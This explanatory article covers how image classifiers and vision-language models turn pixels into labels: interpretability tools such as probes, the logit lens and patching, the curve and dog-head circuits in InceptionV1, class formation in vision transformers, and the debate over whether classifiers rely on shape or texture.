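# How image and vision-language models turn pixels into category labels

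## The parts of the models and the tools for looking inside

Image classifiers and vision-language models are neural networks that take a digital image and return words about it. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat". A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text, usually a question, and writes an answer. Engineers train both kinds on millions of labeled or captioned images instead of programming them with rules for recognizing cats. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until the right words become likely.

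Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print out every number in it, but the numbers come without an explanation. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply one. In image networks, it deals with sensory features and category judgments. A sensory feature is a property of the image itself, such as an edge, colour, texture or slant, as the network represents it. A category judgment is the label or word the network gives for what the image shows. It is an open question whether, and in what sense, a network keeps the two separate, and the answer probably differs between networks.

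### From pixels to a label

For a photograph of a tabby cat that is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the network's only input is 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network (CNN) passes these numbers through a stack of layers made up of filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it and adds up the products. Suppose the left column of weights is −1, the middle column 0 and the right column +1. The sum is 0 on an evenly lit stretch of wall. Where the brightness jumps from 0.2 on the left to 0.8 on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8, so this filter responds to vertical edges that are darker on the left. Its output is a map of where such edges occur. Filters in the next layer work on a stack of these maps, so they can respond to combinations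 of edges such as corners or stripes, and each further layer draws on a wider area of the image. The last layer turns its maps into one raw score per label, called a logit.

The vision transformer (ViT) does not use such filters. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into squares and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, as if they were the words of a sentence. Each square of 16 by 16 pixels, called a patch, contains 768 numbers, and the cat photograph yields 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. The network then passes information between tokens by attention. It computes a "query" and a "key" for every token, and the product of one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first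 receives from the second. The token for a patch with the tip of an ear can therefore receive information about whiskers on the other side of the photograph in the first layer, while a CNN needs several layers to span that distance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that, after training on large amounts of data, ViT did very well against the best CNNs of the time and took substantially less computing power to train.

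A VLM of the common type has a vision encoder, usually a ViT, which turns the photograph into vectors. A connector, often a network of only one or two layers, converts those vectors into the form that a language model takes as input. The language decoder then processes a single sequence, in which the image tokens stand alongside the tokens of the question, and computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It outputs a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next. For the question "What animal is this?" the category judgment is the word "cat"; a question about the fur would draw a different word from the same image tokens. (Some networks label images in yet another way, by comparing a vector for the image with vectors for written descriptions.)

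The step from logits to probabilities is the same in a classifier and in a language decoder. A function called softmax raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(label) = exp(logit of that label) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and gives "tabby cat" a logit of 4, "border collie" 2 and "teapot" 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1 (these add up to 0.99 because of rounding), so given a photograph of a bicycle, the classifier would still divide the full probability among its three labels and choose one of them.

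### Tools for looking inside

Hidden states, or activations, come between the pixels and the logits. Each one is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and position while it processes an input. Most of the methods below read or change hidden states, but the oldest works on the image instead.

A saliency map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would shift one chosen logit. If the map for "tabby cat" is bright around the ears, the score is sensitive to changes in those pixels. The map doesn't show whether the outline, fur or colour of the ears matters.

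A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden states without changing the network. To test for "striped fur", the probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, adds up the weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. High accuracy on new images means that the property can be read from those hidden states. Low accuracy means that either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

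The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the words the model would rank highest if processing stopped there. If "cat" tops the list halfway through the decoder, the state already contains information favouring that word in the form the output layer uses, though later layers may still change the prediction. A list of nonsense words does not show that the state lacks this information, since earlier layers can hold it in another form.

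Ablation removes a hidden state, or one component of it, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many images. If the answer changes, the network depended in some way on what was removed. Removing only the intended information is difficult. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews attempts to delete a single property from language models and describes two ways they fail. The model may still be able to recover the property, or the deletion may damage other properties that tend to occur with it.

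Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on the cat image and on an image of a border collie, copies a hidden state from the collie run into the same place in the cat run, and watches the logits. If the "border collie" logit rises, that state influences the choice. A null result is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the researcher replaced too little. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that, in the VLMs it tested, patching the last token alone did not change the answer but patching the full sequence did.

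A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a hidden state accurately as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. One item might be active on whiskers and hardly anywhere else, which makes it a candidate for a sensory feature that nobody had to specify in advance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that neither accurate reconstruction nor an item's interpretability guarantees that the item plays any causal role in the original network, and that researchers therefore ablate or patch the items they find.

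### Readable information and used information

Most of these cautions arise because information can be readable from a hidden state without being used. It is readable if a probe or lens can recover it, and used if changing it changes the answer. For example, a hidden state might have just two numbers, *a*, which increases with the pointedness of the ears, and *b*, which increases with the brightness of the background. If the next layer computes the cat logit as 4*a* + 0*b*, a probe can recover the brightness from *b* without error, but changing *b* doesn't affect the logit. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a property usually corresponds to a direction in the space they define. If the later layers give that direction no weight, the property is readable but unused.

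A network has no particular reason to remove information it no longer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. More generally, *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input already constrains every later activation, so a probe cannot discover knowledge that the input lacked. Even the pixels of the photograph contain "cat", in the sense that a good enough second network could extract it. A simple probe measures whether the first network has arranged the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

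As *Before the Choice* recounts, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes of language models can score high on properties the models do not need for their task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed the information their probes had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a property's probing score was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

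In vision, the clearest demonstration comes from ViTs that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes read the count accurately from the object tokens of the final layer, although patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the answer, but probes recovered little about the count. The final-layer result is expected if a ViT takes its answer from one summary token, because no information can reach that token from the others after the last round of attention. The middle-layer result illustrates a limit of patching, which shows that a token matters but not whether it carries the count or some intermediate signal that later layers use to work out the count.

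VLMs show the gap on a larger scale. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of two VLMs, LLaVA and Qwen, by whether the model had encoded the visual evidence for the right answer. They estimated that the model had encoded the evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because these figures depend on an imperfect probe, they also derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which are still more than half of each model's errors. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found something similar for diagrams, where every property tested was linearly readable from a single hidden state of the vision encoder.

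It is less clear at what depth visual evidence takes effect. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate decoder layers, but the answer shifted only when they swapped late states. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Compared with control donors that shared the original's label, donor states with a different label shifted answers toward that label in early and middle layers. They did so less consistently at the last block tested, though some labels remained readable in late layers. The two results may be compatible, because image positions can lose their influence once attention has copied their contents to the position that produces the answer, while the state at that position matters through the last layer.

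Failed probes deserve as much suspicion as successful ones. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five concepts on which a VLM answered at least 93% of questions correctly while none of three linear probes got above 67%. Three of the five concepts describe a part of a person, such as the hair, which covers only a few image tokens. The researchers averaged over all the tokens before probing, which may have diluted information that the model itself could pick out.

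The same caution applies to finding where a VLM goes wrong, because a drop in probe accuracy can mean that the network has changed the form of the information without losing any of it. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs* (2026) followed the identity and typical colour of objects in grayscale images through several VLMs. In two of them, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, this information became harder to read in the vision encoder and then readable again after the connector. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that misreport the coordinates of points in a chart. Probes recovered the positions with 100% accuracy in the vision encoder but did less well in the language layers. The paper takes this as a sign of an inefficient hand-off between the two, which may be right, but the drop could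 also come from a change in the form of the information.

A probe may be able to decode a hidden state that has no effect on what the network does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would not have counted such a state as a genuine representation, because he required representations to have causal powers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies his condition to Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Probes could read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. When researchers altered the states for particular squares, the model's outputs changed as expected for the altered board. Together, the probe and intervention results are about as strong as evidence for a representation gets.

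### Where seeing ends and thinking begins

The contrast between sensory features and category judgments resembles the older distinction in philosophy and psychology between perception and cognition. Nes, Sundberg and Watzl (2021), in *The perception/cognition distinction*, review four ways of drawing that distinction: by how the two feel to the subject, by how they represent things, by their place in the architecture of the mind, and by how they connect to the world. The first doesn't help with a network, because nobody can inspect its feelings, if it has any. Researchers can, however, investigate how a network represents things and where it does so.

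Block (2023) gives the fullest recent representation-based account in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. He holds that perception is by nature iconic, or roughly picture-like, and non-conceptual. He calls representations iconic when differences of degree in the world correspond to differences of degree in the representations, and relations among the things represented reappear among the representations. In a thermometer, for example, a higher column stands for a higher temperature. The words "red" and "green" are not iconic, since nothing in the words mirrors how the colours relate. For Block, a concept is an element of thought whose function is in reasoning, problem-solving, deciding and the like.

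Block argues that sorting into categories can be part of perception rather than thinking. The wavelengths in a rainbow change smoothly, but people see bands, and two shades on either side of a boundary look more different than two equally distant shades within one band. Infants show this effect from about four to six months. They look faster at a coloured disk when its background belongs to another colour category than when the background is an equally different shade of the same one. On Block's reading of the experiments, infants do not begin to use colour in thinking about objects until about 11 or 12 months, though they already use shape and kind. They would therefore have colour categories for about half a year before they have colour concepts.

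*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* disputes both halves of this argument. It argues that the infant data do not favour Block's perceptual colour categories over models without them, and that infants may well conceptualise colours but find only certain colour changes surprising. It also defends the possibility that perceiving something as red requires a concept, while perceiving an exact shade does not. The paper offers a useful test for whether a system represents a category explicitly, which is whether some separable part of the representation stands for the category and nothing more specific. The word "green" in a sentence passes this test, but a photograph of grass fails because whatever in it encodes green also encodes a particular shade.

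In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross questions the part of Block's account that treats perception as iconic, or picture-like. If iconic states represent by degrees, it is unclear how one could represent something as a face, since one thing is hardly more of a face than another. Gross considers several replies Block could give. Perception might represent a graded property that ordinary language describes in all-or-nothing terms, or it might stretch a smooth range near the boundaries and squeeze it elsewhere, which leaves it smooth. Block could also stop requiring degrees and require only that representations form a space that mirrors the space of things represented. That would work for speech sounds, which have neighbours in such a space, but it is unclear what the neighbours of "being an object" would be. Gross concludes that each reply has drawbacks,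 but does not claim that the problem is fatal.

Other critics object to Block's account of each side of the border between seeing and thinking. People shown a rapid series of pictures, each for 13 milliseconds, can tell better than chance whether it included, for example, a car. According to Nes and colleagues, Eric Mandelbaum concludes that this is too fast for thought to help and that perception itself must deliver concepts. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) objects that much thinking depends on iconic representations too.

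None of this automatically applies to machines. Block's evidence comes from actual creatures, and he says he is less certain about robots. *Seeing fast and thinking slow* (Firestone and Phillips, 2023) lists artificial systems among the cases on which Block's markers of perception have yet to be tested. Whether or not Block is right, a correct label is not by itself evidence of a concept. If he is right, sorting can happen without concepts, and if his critics are right about human perception, it still has to be shown that a network sorts the way humans do. In the three-label classifier above, the "tabby cat" logit feeds only into softmax, so it plays no part in any reasoning. A VLM can go on to write that cats are mammals, but one would still have to show that the internal state that produces the label also drives the inference.

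### Three questions for every case

The dispute suggests three things to find out about any network, and none of them presupposes an answer to it.

Researchers can use probes, the logit lens and patching to test whether sensory features and the category judgment sit at different places in the network. Probes and the logit lens, applied layer by layer, give an initial estimate of where each becomes readable, and patching shows where each still affects the output. These locations can differ, as they did in the counting ViTs, so a claim about where the network represents the count needs to specify which of the two it means.

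To test whether they differ in format, with one graded and the other discrete, a researcher can blend the photograph of the cat into the one of the collie in small steps. A graded state changes gradually with the image, while a discrete one stays the same and then changes abruptly. Probabilities can be misleading here, because the 0.84 for "tabby cat" varies smoothly but does not mean that the animal is 84 percent tabby. Gross makes a similar point about speech. A representation of the sound /b/ can be more or less active without representing the sound as more or less of a /b/, and the degree of activity may instead reflect confidence.

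Interventions can test whether a network's label and its representation of colour can change independently. Brain damage sometimes provides a similar test in people. Block describes colour agnosia, in which patients cannot name colours or say whether a blue or a yellow banana is the odd one, although many of them pass a standard test for colour blindness and their eyes go straight to a yellow disk on a background of another colour. In a network, an intervention might change the label while a probe still decodes the same colour from the hidden states, or change the colour and leave the label alone. Trying both is useful because a network could compute its label from the colour, in which case the label can change on its own but changing the colour will tend to change the label too.

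## How InceptionV1 detects dogs and cars from edges and parts

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. About a hundred of the categories are dog breeds. In 2020, InceptionV1 became the first image classifier in which researchers traced a category detector back through the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from single units, each consisting of one filter and the map of responses it produces. They called a set of units and the weights between them a circuit, and claimed that a patient researcher can work out the algorithm that a circuit implements.

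Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divides the study of a circuit into two steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight of 0.3 between two neurons means little unless you know that the first one responds to wheels.

### Feature visualization

To find out what a unit responds to, the team relied heavily on feature visualization, in which an algorithm makes an image that excites one unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and computes, for every pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the unit's activation. It then moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation on image *x*, each step is

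new *x* = *x* + (small step size) × (gradient of *f* at *x*)

Feature visualization starts from noise and uses a gradient to change the image repeatedly, usually with constraints that make the result easier to interpret. The noise turns into curves for a unit that detects curves, and into a dog with impossible anatomy for one of the dog-head units. A saliency map uses the same kind of gradient but leaves the image unchanged.

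Olah and colleagues regard these pictures as causal evidence, since everything in them is there because it made the unit fire more. But the pictures show only what excites a unit most. To see how it responds to other images, the researchers also looked at dataset examples, which are ImageNet photographs that excite the unit to various degrees.

### Curve detectors

The best-studied units in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in an early layer called 3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to one orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the unit's activation gradually falls and the next unit's rises. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them.

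Unit 379, one of the ten, might have been a clock detector, because clocks appear in many of the photographs that activate it most strongly. To rule this out, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to unit 379, which showed that the unit was responding to curved edges. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of activation well. However, unit 379 fires weakly far more often than strongly, and he noticed no curve in many of the images behind the weak responses. When the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output. They attributed the other 45% to labeling errors and noise. Labeling errors certainly explain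 some of it, because multiplying activations by weights revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 45% is a large share to explain by errors and noise.

Drawn stimuli gave cleaner results. The team rendered curves of every orientation and many radii, and the best ones raised unit 379's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the unit less than curves did, and its response grew as the researchers made the corners rounder. One weakness was that changes in a drawn curve that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

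The weights show how the detector works. Layer 3a, the layer before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors. Each one connects to a unit in 3b through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two units respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The unit in 3b therefore responds when simpler detectors fire along an arc, each for a piece of curve running in the right direction. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. Suppose five positions along the arc each have a weight of 0.5 and the matching simpler detector fires with a strength of 2 at all of them. The weighted sum is 5. If the opposing detector fires there instead, with weights of −0.5, the sum is −5, and the network replaces negative sums with zero. Real curve detectors also have many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

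Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then used these ideas to build curve detectors by setting every weight by hand. The artificial units responded to drawn curves roughly as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is the strongest evidence in the investigation, because a description of the algorithm that lacked an essential part would probably have produced units that behaved differently. However, the artificial and trained units may still respond differently to photographs.

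Curve detectors are sensory features, and their format is graded. Curves at similar orientations activate overlapping sets of units, so relations among curves are reflected in relations among activations, much as Block requires of iconic representations. Features in the next layer, 4a, are harder to classify as shapes or objects. Unit 406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles, until dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues say that abstract shapes and worldly objects are separate in most of the network, but that in 4a the researcher has to make a judgment call. InceptionV1 therefore represents the two mostly at different depths, with unclear cases in between.

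### Cars and dog heads

A unit in the later layer 4c detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, so its response depends on how the parts are arranged as well as on which parts are present. If the weights work as described, a scrap heap with wheels lying on top of car windows should excite the unit less than a parked car.

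InceptionV1 detects dog heads over four layers. For three of them, it maintains two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway have negative weights to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. A unit for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The pathways then merge in units that respond to a dog's head facing either way. These units' positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts from both pathways converge on the same point.

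Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the dog-head circuit. A network could more easily detect dogs from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and some researchers suspect that image classifiers rely on little more than texture. The circuit is good evidence against the strongest form of that suspicion, at least for this network. But Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections, which carry information about parts of a head to the later head detectors without passing through the left and right pathways, so the network may well also detect dogs from a jumble of parts.

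There is less evidence for these two circuits than for curves. The researchers supported the dog-head detector with feature visualization, dataset examples and the weights, and suggested rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles as a further test. They also planned to edit the weights, which would have tested directly whether the pathways work as described. The evidence for the car detector comes mainly from its weights. Neither unit is enough to determine the category label. A dog-head unit can contribute to the logit of any of the hundred or so breeds, so the network must still distinguish a border collie from a beagle.

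### Units with unrelated meanings

Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these don't share a subtle feature, because feature visualization produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such units, called polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits because a single weight between two units with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections.

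The car circuit suggests how a single unit can come to respond to unrelated things. Layer 4c has a unit devoted to cars, but the next layer has none. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units.

A network with two units can illustrate superposition. Suppose unit A fires for dachshunds and cars, and unit B for poodles and cars, so both firing together indicates a car. A later unit can detect the car by computing A + B − 1 and replacing negative results with zero, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. It also gives 1, wrongly indicating a car, when a dachshund and a poodle appear together. Superposition therefore causes few errors when the features that share units seldom occur in the same place.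 Large layers can also represent far more features than this example suggests, because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for superposition ample, though they are writing about neural networks in general rather than image classifiers. If they are right, looking for "the car unit" or "the cat unit" is often a mistake, and researchers should look for directions that combine many units.

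### Doubts about the pictures

Feature visualization has proved less reliable. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can be fooled by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. The circuit distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization and processes the two differently. Visualizations of the last layer then showed whatever the researchers chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

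Because few people would tamper with a network in this way, the researchers also examined the original InceptionV1. They used the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known label. A good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scored this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so the activations from a cat visualization were about as different from those for cat photographs as from those for pictures of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

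Another reason for caution is that two units can respond most strongly to the same image and still respond differently to every other image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong further knowledge about a unit, its visualizations cannot guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new image will bring it closer to its maximum or its minimum. They recommend always combining visualization with other methods, and using it to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

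These results weaken some of the findings on InceptionV1 more than others. The evidence for the curve detectors hardly depends on feature visualization, because it also comes from drawn curves, hand-sorted photographs and hand-set weights. The argument that the cat-and-car unit has no hidden common theme depends on feature visualization much more. However, Geirhos and colleagues ran their comparison on last-layer units, so it doesn't settle how misleading the visualizations are for units in the middle layers.

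### Splitting the mixed units

Olah and colleagues had hoped someone would find a way to separate polysemantic units into pure features. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers. The ten known curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations. Cammarata and colleagues had partly explained these gaps by "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder found features that behaved like ordinary curve detectors for several of the missing orientations and that had not been visible in single units.

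The autoencoder split one of the double-curve units into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity, which pushes them to use fewer features at once. The third feature's strongest responses became weaker, and those of the two curve detectors became stronger. Another unit, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, seemed to split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector.

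Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents selected examples, not a systematic count. She also did not remove the new curve detectors to see how later layers would change. The new detectors respond to drawn curves about as clearly as the original ten, but there is less evidence that the network uses them.

Researchers have also proposed that superposition explains adversarial examples, which are images with changes so slight that people hardly notice them but that make a classifier give a different label. Gorton and Lewis argue this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a paper that the interpretability company Goodfire listed in August 2025. The two-unit network above suggests why this might happen. A dachshund already activates half of the code for "car", so an attacker has to raise only unit B. Superposition might also help explain the fragile responses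 of the curve detectors, although those could have other causes.

### How a class forms in a vision transformer

A ViT mixes information by attention, so researchers can't simply read its circuits off grids of weights as they did in InceptionV1. They can start from the output layer instead. Besides the image patches, a standard ViT trained on labeled images has a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. All the tokens pass through a series of blocks. Each block applies attention, then a small network (an MLP) that processes every token separately. After the last block, the ViT multiplies the class token's hidden state by one learned vector per label to get the logits.

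Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, multiplied the hidden states of the patches by the same class vectors after every block. This is the logit lens applied to pieces of an image. Nothing in training directly required the patches to line up with those vectors, so the result could have been nonsense. They scored each patch by the position of the correct label in its ranking:

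score = 1 − (number of labels ranked above the correct one) / (number of labels)

With 1,000 labels and a photograph of a tabby, a patch scores 1 if it ranks "tabby cat" first and 0.99 if it ranks ten other labels higher.

In all seven ViTs tested, the average score rose from block to block. In ViT-B/32, a 12-block model with large patches, the correct label ranked first for 60.73% of patches by the last block. Patches on the object reached high scores earlier than patches on the background, but in the deeper blocks the background patches scored highly too.

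To find out where this information comes from, Vilas and colleagues prevented the patches of ViT-B/32 from attending to each other. The share of patches that ranked the correct label first fell to 0.12%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 labels. Cutting the link between the patches and the class token made no difference to the patches. So the class information in a patch depends on other patches, since the patch's own pixels are not enough and the information does not come from the class token.

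Those other patches don't have to show the object. When the researchers deleted every patch on the object from the input, the correct label still ranked first for 38.68% of the background patches, down from 56.24%. When they deleted the background instead, the share among object patches fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. The class vector for an animal apparently matches its usual surroundings as well as its body, which makes it very useful for picking the right label but a poor candidate for a concept of the animal alone.

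Attention layers act earlier than the MLPs and shift many patches slightly towards the correct class. The MLPs make stronger changes, mostly near the second-to-last block. There, the network's mechanism for promoting the correct class was active more often on images that the network went on to classify correctly.

Much of this class information doesn't affect the label because, as in the ViTs that count objects, the final states of the patches come too late to influence it. The exception is one of the seven models, which averages its patches instead of using a class token, so their final states do affect the label. In the ImageNet models, the share of photographs with at least one patch that ranked the correct label first was also higher than the model's accuracy, so some misclassified photographs must have had such a patch. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each image has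 dozens of patches and only one has to rank the correct label first.

Vilas and colleagues also compared their approach with linear probes, which were better at recovering the class in some layers. But when the researchers deleted patches in order of their probe scores, the scores did not significantly predict how much the network's decision depended on those patches. A better measure used the class vectors to estimate how much the class token would gain from attending more to a given patch. With that ranking, they could delete up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, without reducing accuracy.

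A demonstration with Prisma, an open-source library for looking inside vision transformers, shows a direct intervention changing a label. For a picture of a cat, the logits for "tabby cat" and "border collie" separated from the logit for "banana" at the eighth layer. On another cat photograph, the logit lens first labeled the patches as a dog, just before block 9, and then as a cat one block later. Two photographs are very little evidence, but both are consistent with a network that identifies a furry animal before it identifies which kind.

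The developers then looked for a place in the model where they could change the prediction from cat to dog. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which gather information from the other tokens in parallel. In head 4 of layer 11, they replaced what the head had gathered for the class token with the corresponding numbers from another run, and the prediction changed from "tabby cat" to "border collie". In the original run, this head had drawn on the patches with the cat's ears and face. The intervention shows that the head's output can decide between these two labels for this picture, but not what form the information had at that point. The head may have passed on the shape of the ears, which later steps turned into "cat", or it may have collected "cat" from patches that already contained it.

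## Whether ImageNet classifiers rely on shape or texture

The car and dog-head circuits in InceptionV1 respond to the arrangement of parts, but a network can contain such circuits and still classify most images by textures such as fur or skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. The finding became one of the best-known claims about image classifiers, and researchers were still arguing over it in 2026.

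### Cats with elephant skin

A cue is any property of an object, such as its outline, skin or colour, that helps to identify it. Geirhos and colleagues collected ten photographs of objects on white backgrounds and three photographs of textures for each of 16 everyday categories. The texture for "elephant" was a close-up of skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only images that all four CNNs in the experiment classified correctly.

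They combined the photographs using style transfer, an algorithm that itself uses a CNN. To put elephant skin on a cat, the algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until the CNN's responses match its responses to the cat photograph, and statistics about which filters respond together match those for the elephant skin. These statistics ignore where in the image the filters respond, so they carry over the skin without the elephant's outline. This produced 1,280 images, 1,200 of which mixed two different categories. Each mixed image contains both competing cues, whereas a blue banana conflicts with what a model has learned about bananas.

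Ten people judged the images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them only which category they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong. For the CNNs, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same 16 categories.

Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. Other participants were told to ignore the shape and pick the texture, but they still chose the shape surprisingly often.

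Two further results suggested that the training images cause the preference for texture. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that cannot combine information across more than a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0% of photographs, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so a network can do well on ImageNet without processing any object as a whole. The second result came from repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

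### What the shape-bias score leaves out

These percentages are values of a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a CNN labels 100 cue-conflict images, 20 by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else. Its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%. Another CNN that labels 5 by shape, 15 by texture and 80 as something else also has a shape bias of 25%, although it recognises neither cue in most of the images.

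The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither an image's shape nor its texture, and real networks give many such answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reported that a ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the test images and the texture for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. When they trained the network with an edge filter on half of the images, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Most of that increase came from a drop in texture answers to 38.9%, since shape answers rose only to 12.8%.

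Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, which made the networks worse at classifying ordinary photographs but raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict images. They then scored the response to each cue separately by the rank of the correct label, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. On a new set of images, the scores for shape and texture both fell. Without the raw rates, a rising shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network has become better at recognising shapes.

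### Problems with the images and the buttons

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to how the experiment presented its cues. One is that the textures include parts of objects. An image of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, contains pieces of chair with their contours and colours, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to small shapes.

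Their next objection is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. If an aeroplane fills a third of the image, only that third shows its shape, while the clock texture covers the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment that lends this some support. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced. However, they considered those images harder to interpret, because filled silhouettes separate shape from texture less cleanly.

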